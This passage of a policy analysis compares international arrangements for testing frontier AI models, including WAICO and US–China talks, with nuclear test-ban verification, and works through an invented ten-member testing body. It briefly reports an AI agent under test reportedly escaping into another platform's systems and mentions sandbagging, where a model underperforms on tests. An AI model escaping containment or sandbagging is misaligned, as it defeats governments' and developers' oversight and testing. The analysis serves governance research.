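The US government could still give the institutes in London or Tokyo what it withholds from the public, but they would have to take the American findings largely on trust unless they could repeat the tests. Thirty days is also a short time for several governments to examine one model, particularly if the company has to approve each government's access. A framework tied to release may miss models that a company uses only internally.

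Sharing with China would be much harder. The administration treats advanced models partly as technology to keep from China, and a detailed report on what a model can do in a cyberattack could help an adversary as well as a regulator.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main institutional proposal is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai, which Premier Li Qiang put forward in July 2025. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, describes WAICO in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) as developing countries' counterpart to an existing partnership linked to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

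Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) also lists Brazil and Ethiopia among the signatories. It reports that the organisation operates outside the UN system, although the UN Secretary-General attended the ceremony. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July. None of these countries belongs to the institutes' network.

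Unlike the network, WAICO has a treaty. It will also have a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. The Council can grant observer status, which might allow an outside government to attend without joining, although the United States has shown no sign of wanting to.

The organisation's purpose has little to do with testing, though its structure might suggest otherwise. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI products work together and supporting open-source software. The organisation also aims to promote safe AI, but the RCC lists no power to test a model, inspect a developer or collect test results.

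WAICO could still affect testing through its work on standards. CEIAS suggests that WAICO could make AI safer worldwide if it encouraged stricter safety tests for Chinese and other models. CEIAS also warns that Chinese norms may spread along with Chinese models and infrastructure and deepen the geopolitical divide. If WAICO and the institutes' network each wrote their own testing standards, each might give little weight to results that met only the other's standards.

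China ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption, ratifies agreement* (2026) reports. Ratification took less than four months, whereas China has not ratified the test-ban treaty in thirty years. The legislature's published decision is a single sentence with no reservations. Ratifying quickly was easy because the agreement does not appear to restrict anything China wants to do with AI.

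Three days later a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). He said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and on building the abilities of developing countries, but did not mention testing.

WAICO needs only three ratifications to start work. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, sees a problem with so low a threshold. With three members, the quorum would be two and a single vote in favour could carry a decision, which would make the organisation close to a bilateral arrangement. This may not last long if the other signatories ratify soon, but they are not obliged to.

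### Testing inside China

China also tests AI at home, through several bodies. Since 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required a security assessment of many generative AI services before companies offer them to the public. These assessments cover forbidden political content as well as safety. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and state research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented as a counterpart to AI safety institutes abroad.

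An association of this kind can exchange research with foreign institutes, but whether it could promise anything for the Chinese government is less clear. The government divides responsibility for AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the science and industry ministries, the planning agency and the internet regulator as supporting agencies in earlier talks with the United States. Several of them would probably have to agree to a joint test.

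### The US–China talks of 2026

Those earlier talks took place in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were badly matched because the United States sent technical experts, led by White House and State Department officials, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs attributes the mismatch to different aims, with China treating the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship and the Americans wanting a specialised channel for managing risks.

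Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant, expected the two governments to try to agree on basic terms, such as which of the most advanced models count as "frontier models". They would need such a definition before deciding which models to test.

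The first round had taken place by 24 September. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). He then received Xi in Washington. On 25 September the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is".

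Both governments nevertheless committed in writing to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly the same. The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council wrote "in November 2026".

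The texts also describe the subject of the talks differently. The White House refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI throughout. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". The difference may be only one of style, but specialists generally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so the two governments could later disagree about which incidents the channel covers.

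Neither passage defines an incident or requires either government to report one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which suggests that they were thinking more about emergencies than routine monitoring.

Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, argues that regular contact between the United States and China has become more important since an OpenAI agent under test reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. A channel for such contact would have let the United States tell China about the incident quickly, but China would have learned only what the Americans chose to say and could not have examined the model.

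The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Both phrases are a clear change from Trump's position in September, but neither is a rule that anyone could test a model against. The United States had tightened its controls on advanced AI chips just before the meeting.

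Bessent went further after the talks, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) did not find this agreement in any written statement from either side.

| Point | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Written texts from both governments, September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written texts from both governments, September |
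| Use of the term "super intelligence" | The White House's account; the Chinese text has "AI" |
| "Minimum" or "joint" guardrails | Trump's remarks, November |
| AI "always under human control" | China's account, November |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's remarks, November |

Even the written commitments need officials who can carry them out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that unless both governments have agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". The United States has such an agency in CAISI, but the Treasury leads the talks. Tsinghua CISS complains that the Chinese side has not publicly set out a clear agenda and so leaves the Americans to shape the discussion.

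### Who pays, tests, shares and is bound

The table compares the four arrangements. Entries marked "probably" give the most likely position where governments have not published the terms.

| | Institutes' network | US pre-release access | WAICO | US–China talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Member | Runs it | Not a known signatory | Takes part |
| China | Not a member | Outside it | Founder and host | Takes part |
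| Who funds it | Each member, probably | US government and developers, probably | Not clear | Each government, probably |
| Who hosts tests | National institutes | US government, probably with developers | No listed testing role | Nobody |
| Who shares results | Members, selectively | Not public | No listed role | Either government may report an incident once the channel works |
| Who receives results | Members; the public gets the guidance | US government | No listed role | The other government |
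| Who accepts binding duties | Nobody | Nobody under the order, though the government has used export controls | States that ratify, once the agreement is in force | Nobody, under the published texts |

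## Which lessons carry over to an interim AI body

The test-ban Commission shows that rival states can build and run a monitoring network together while some of them refuse to ratify the treaty. An interim AI body could probably copy the Commission's work on methods, training and shared equipment. It would be much harder to copy the network's ability to detect a test by an uncooperative state, because outsiders have no reliable way to observe what an unreleased AI model can do.

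### Comparisons with nuclear test monitoring

Most writers who compare AI with nuclear governance overlook the Commission. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and the Commission does not feature in the review. The works that propose an international institution often model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which mainly checks what states declare about their nuclear material. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on solar geoengineering, explains that the test-ban network differs from most verification regimes because it observes explosions directly rather than relying on states' reports about themselves.

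Most writers who do draw on the test ban find it encouraging. In the Center for Humane Technology podcast interview *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress argues that seismic monitoring made it possible to agree on a ban on underground tests. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security adds that governments should have verification technology ready before they agree on exactly what to govern. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, also recommends doing the technical work while a political opening still seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, think verification could widen the range of AI risks on which the two countries can cooperate.

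Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, draw more directly on the network. They studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral treaties, and these inspectors used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The AI organisation they propose would continuously monitor power-grid data, chip exports, the use of cloud services and data that companies volunteer, and would send inspectors when something looked wrong. But they assume an AI treaty already exists, so their design does not settle what an interim body could do.

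Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws a more cautious lesson from the same history. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not findings from seismology, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Daley expects similar disputes over how large a secret AI training run a monitor must be able to detect, and how quickly. Opponents could treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

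Brookings rejects the arms control model for the US–China talks altogether. It wants the talks to remain a modest exchange of technical practice on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, with access to American models not open to negotiation. Such an exchange would be closer to the work of the existing network of government institutes than to the Commission's.

The test-ban record fits Daley's account better than Fist's. Detection has improved greatly since the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the United States still has not ratified it. Fist also says that no signatory has tested a nuclear weapon, but the United States now disputes this about China. Governments have good reason to develop AI verification early, but they should not expect agreement to follow just because the technology works.

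### The hopeful argument

The case for an interim AI body has three premises:

1. The Commission built up skill, data and trust while some of its most important members had not ratified the treaty.
2. It could do so because preparing for verification costs a state much less than accepting a ban.
3. Preparing to test AI would also be cheap enough for states to start before they accepted any limits.

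Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, comes closest to making this argument. Baker notes that the monitoring network works without the treaty in force, and that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends first building an incomplete verification system for AI, with legal powers that governments could quickly extend later.

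*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), gives the third premise some support. They judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a common purpose, because a joint institution normally shows its members how it uses their contributions. They estimate that developing the ability to verify rules about what data centres compute would take perhaps five years of serious effort. A joint testing laboratory would be a form of pooling, so states could probably start one now.

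The first premise is right about skill and data but weaker on trust. The United States and China had both belonged to the Commission for almost thirty years when the United States accused China of a secret test. Membership gave both countries access to the same recordings, but this did not resolve their dispute.

The Commission also built on work that began long before it existed. Daley points out that the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body of seismologists, spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the treaty's verification system. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites another precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways of monitoring a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground tests and that neither had yet ratified. These examples suggest that rivals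 can test methods together before a treaty binds them, but also that the work takes a long time.

The Commission also had the advantage of preparing for a finished treaty, which listed the stations and their coordinates. An interim AI body would probably have no agreed text. Egan thinks governments can develop the technology without one, while Panda stresses how difficult and important definitions are. The body might spend years learning to test for one danger, and governments might then decide to limit a different one.

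AI also changes much faster than nuclear explosions do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear non-proliferation regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. The test-ban treaty has gone thirty years without entering into force, or 15 to 60 of those cycles. A well-maintained seismometer can still work after twenty years, but a set of AI tests would need constant revision. Daley therefore recommends short rounds of joint testing, which could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

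Baker's history illustrates the risk of starting with an incomplete system. The IAEA's original inspections covered only the nuclear facilities that states declared, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret ones without the agency noticing. Governments strengthened the system after Iraq came close to making a nuclear weapon. The members of an AI body might also leave a known gap open until a near-disaster.

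### What outsiders can observe without consent

A state that tests a large nuclear weapon cannot stop the shock waves from crossing its borders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they occur.

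But AI development leaves physical evidence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers the objection that AI is intangible by noting that frontier developers need very expensive equipment and a lot of energy. Chip production is also concentrated. Fist says Nvidia designs about 90% of the world's AI chips, and that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of those. Other governments can therefore estimate a state's computing power from chip sales, satellite images and power use.

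They cannot so easily learn what the computers are doing. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot reliably learn the details of one another's computations without cooperation. Egan says that, in early research, the pattern of chip activity can be used to distinguish training a model from running one. But even a perfect measurement of this kind would not show what a new model could do.

The table compares how much other states could learn if a government refused to cooperate. The entries for AI are inferences from these technical limits.

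| Evidence | Available without consent? | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Shock waves from a large nuclear test | Yes | Stations in several other countries |
| Size and power use of a large data centre | Mostly | Satellite images and chip sales |
| Abilities of a released model | Mostly | Public access or a downloaded copy |
| Abilities of an unreleased model | No | Leaks or espionage, neither reliable |
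| An incident inside a developer's systems | Rarely | Reports from staff or outside victims |

Even a government that consents could mislead the testers by giving them a weaker model than the one it uses. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to superintelligence development, suggests running the tests inside a protected part of a chip that can prove which model it ran. However, existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state. Harack and colleagues also list an unsolved problem called "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in a test than it can.

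The test-ban network faces a similar risk of false data, so its stations digitally sign their recordings. A forged recording of a large event would also conflict with recordings from other countries, but an AI body would have no such independent check on an unreleased model.

### What members gain and lose by sharing

A state that shares seismic data usually gives away little, and in return it receives data from the rest of the world, which it can use to study earthquakes as well as nuclear tests. But China held back data it considered sensitive, and Russia probably withheld radionuclide data that might have revealed how a missile engine worked. An AI body would probably face such conflicts between sharing data and protecting secrets routinely.

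Daley points out that a monitor checking whether a training run stayed below an agreed limit might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily the developer uses them. The answers could also reveal how quickly the state can mobilise computing power and how a leading company works. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that verification under their proposal risks leaking sensitive information. They expect that inspectors will at first need continuing physical access to chips.

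In Daley's view, these problems reinforce one another. Fear of spying makes a government restrict the data it provides, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then demand more access to remove the doubt, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis may not help, because a rival could use it to extract more secrets from the same data, including data it stored years earlier.

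Careful design can reduce what a test reveals. Fist describes an X-ray scanner that inspectors used at a Soviet missile factory under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. It measured a missile's diameter accurately enough to identify a banned type but did not show the parts of the design that the Soviet Union wanted to keep secret.

Harack and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, with a data centre in a neutral country where both sides would inspect the hardware and the testing software. If the software could not settle a question, a human assessor could examine the material and report only whether it complied with the rules. Either side could reserve the right to wipe the machines if it feared an attack. The researchers think states could start building such a centre immediately, although some of the security problems have no publicly known solution.

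This would protect secrets by giving members much less information than signatories of the test-ban treaty receive. A government that receives only a yes or a no has to trust the test, and it learns little that could help it make its own models safer. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on nuclear safety cooperation, which found that sharing more complex technologies requires closer technical cooperation and a high degree of trust. An interim body would start with very little trust between its two most important members.

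Commercial secrets might be as hard to protect as military ones. Baker reports that states leading in an industry seemed especially worried that inspectors would learn its secrets. During negotiations over IAEA inspections, the nuclear-weapon states helped ease concerns about unfair competition by volunteering their own commercial nuclear plants for inspection. The United States and China could make a comparable offer by accepting the same tests as everyone else. But they would give up more than the other members, because most of the valuable secrets would be theirs.

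### A hypothetical body with ten members

None of these writers works through a case where one important member pays but does not share its results, while another shares its results but does not pay. The following example is therefore inference, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose ten states set up a testing body with a budget of $100 million a year. States P and S each owe $30 million, and the other eight owe $5 million each. Their developers produce ten frontier models a year: five in P, four in S and one in another member state. Staff and a secure facility cost $40 million, and a full test of one model costs $6 million. If everyone cooperates, the body can test all ten models, which uses its entire budget.

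| Situation | Income | Models offered | Full tests affordable | Full tests run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | $100 million | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| P pays but withholds | $100 million | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| S shares but does not pay | $70 million | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Both at once | $70 million | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The body runs five full tests in each of the last three situations, but it does not learn the same things from them.

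If P withholds its models and results, the body can still test the five models from the other states. If it finds that one of them can help a beginner carry out a serious cyberattack, it can warn its members that at least one frontier model has this ability. But if it finds that none of the five has the ability, it cannot say that no frontier model does, because one of P's might. The body has $30 million to spare, but it cannot use that money to get access to P's models if P refuses.

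The body could also learn something about P by testing its models once their developers had released them, and by estimating the size of its data centres. S might pass on intelligence about P, as governments do for the IAEA, which Baker says relies heavily on such tips to find secret facilities. But P would probably dismiss accusations from its main rival, and the body could not check them by testing the model. P might stay silent only to protect a company's secrets, so its silence would not show that it was hiding something dangerous.

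If S shares but does not pay, the body has access to every model and can choose which to examine. It might run a light test of all ten at $1 million each, then give the three most worrying a full test. Together, these tests would cost $28 million of the $30 million left after fixed costs. The body could reach at least a tentative conclusion about the whole frontier, and fully test the other seven models later if more money arrived. It might have to accept S's own reports on some models without repeating the tests, which would make its findings less independent.

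Non-payment would probably harm an AI body faster than it has harmed the Commission, whose stations can run for years on ageing equipment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the annual pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A body that could not pay competitive salaries would soon lose its best testers, and its methods would not keep up with new models.

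If P withholds models and S stops paying in the same year, the body has enough money to test every model it receives. Its accounts balance and it has no backlog, but it has no information about half of the frontier models. A report that gave only the number of completed tests would not show this gap.

The arrangement would also be unfair to both S and P. P would pay to learn about S's models without revealing its own, and S would have its models tested at other states' expense. Either government could use the other's conduct to justify its own, and S might well stop sharing before P started.

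For an AI body, withholding is more serious than non-payment, at least in the short term, because other members can make up missing money but cannot supply P's models. In the test-ban network, by contrast, stations in Kazakhstan can partly replace missing data from stations in China.

### Membership, publication and contracts

Published AI proposals give little guidance on how to run a body whose most important members are still not bound by a treaty. The test-ban record is more useful, but applying it to AI again requires inference.

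The Commission gives a seat to every state that signs the treaty. An AI body could do the same for states that sign a short founding document, which would oblige them to pay their share but would not limit their AI development. This is probably the easiest way to bring in both the United States and China.

The drawback is that states that have accepted no limits help run the body. If it aimed for consensus, as the Commission does, a member could block a test that might embarrass it. Harack and colleagues identify the same problem in a scheme for jointly licensing AI chips, where requiring every participant to approve a licence gives each one a veto. Majority voting would prevent this, but an outvoted state could withdraw its models or leave.

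Scher and colleagues would instead give control to an Executive Council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. They argue that this would reflect where the power to develop AI lies. It would also give the other members less say over a body they were helping to pay for, and a disagreement between the two countries could stop its work.

Publishing lists of payments and data gaps would be cheap, and an AI body could give more detail than the Commission does. For each member, it could publish how much the member owed and paid, how many models the body had asked to test, and how many it had received. In the ten-member example, this would reveal both P's refusal and S's debt.

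Publicity might not change either government's behaviour. The United States has fallen behind on its dues despite the Commission's lists, and it is unclear whether publicity brought any of the Russian stations back online in 2019. The AI body's lists would mainly help other members judge how much to rely on its findings.

Even a simple count could reveal a developer's new model if few people knew it existed. Daley warns that a series of summary reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. The body could publish the figures several months late, but members would then also learn about gaps later. A state might also leave the body if it felt publicly shamed.

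In China, certified stations sent no data until the contract talks ended. An AI body could avoid this problem by refusing to approve a testing site until the host had agreed to a contract setting out which models it would provide, how quickly, for how long and at whose expense. The contract should also say how the host would prove that it had provided the right model.

A strict rule would delay some useful work. Chinese stations sent data for years before the Commission certified them, so an AI body should probably accept trial results while it negotiates. Both the developer and its government would need to sign the agreement, because the government could otherwise order the company to stop. Even that would not guarantee access, since Russia's stations stopped sending data in 2019 while its facility agreement was in force.

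### Budget shares and access to results

The Commission relies so heavily on American and Chinese dues that it faces a large shortfall if either state refuses to pay. An AI body could cap each member's share of dues. If the Commission had capped shares at 10% in 2025, no state could have withheld more than about $14 million, less than half of what the United States owed.

Other members would have had to pay for this protection. With the American and Chinese shares at 10% each, the remaining signatories would have owed 80% of the budget instead of 58%, an increase of about 38%. In the ten-member example, a 15% cap would raise each small member's dues from $5 million to $8.75 million. If S then stopped paying, the body could afford seven full tests instead of five. But P and S would contribute less and might therefore care less whether the body succeeded.

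A reserve fund would be less disruptive, because members could build it up while everyone was paying. The Commission drew on separate funds in 2025 when its dues fell short. A reserve would cover a shortfall only temporarily, though, and members might object to paying in advance for another state's possible default.

An AI body could give detailed results only to members that provided their own models for testing. The Commission does not make access to its results depend on contributions. This rule would give P a reason to cooperate, because P would have to share its models to learn what the tests of S's models had found.

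This might be a weak incentive, because a state with many frontier models has its own experts and needs the body less. It would also be unfair to the seven members with no frontier models unless they could qualify in another way, for example by paying in full or lending staff. Withholding an urgent warning from one member could endanger all members, so the body should share such warnings with everyone.

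The body should be more careful about tying access to money. If it cut off S for not paying, S might stop providing its models, and the body could replace the missing money but not the models. Taking away S's vote, as the Commission does with members in arrears, would be less risky.

### Entry into force and exit

An AI treaty should not copy the rule that has kept the test-ban treaty out of force for thirty years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty on the computing power used for advanced AI, would need only two ratifications and would enter into force 60 days after the second. No single state could block it, but it could take effect without the United States or China.

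Scher and colleagues regard both the United States and China as essential to a treaty. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped advanced AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A treaty that bound only one of the two countries would probably not last long.

In the ten-member example, the treaty could require seven ratifications, including one from either P or S. Neither could then block the treaty alone, though the two could still block it together. But whichever ratified first would accept any limits on development while its rival remained free of them. To avoid this, the treaty could bring the body's powers to inspect and ask for explanations into force first, and delay those limits until both had ratified. The first to ratify would still have to open its facilities to inspectors before its rival did.

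An entry-into-force rule cannot keep a state in the treaty once the treaty is in force. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had unlimited duration but allowed either side to leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The United States left in 2002. The draft compute-cap treaty has a very similar exit clause.

Negotiators could make an AI agreement harder to leave. Under the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, a state must give 12 months' notice to leave, and it remains bound if it is in an armed conflict when that period ends. But no state with nuclear weapons has signed the treaty, so its exit terms have yet to restrain one. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could place some of their computers in neutral data centres and would risk losing those computers if they left an agreement. A government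 that expected to need the computers in a crisis might refuse to join.

The Commission asks little of members that have not ratified the treaty and lets them keep their benefits. Russia, for example, kept its benefits after revoking its ratification. An interim AI body would probably need similarly easy terms at first, and would have to accept that some members would get more than they contributed.

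In the ten-member example, if P left while S was still not paying, the body's income would fall to $40 million, which would cover its fixed costs but no tests. The other eight members could restore the lost $30 million by paying $3.75 million more each. If S left instead, the body could still afford five full tests, but it would have only one model to test.
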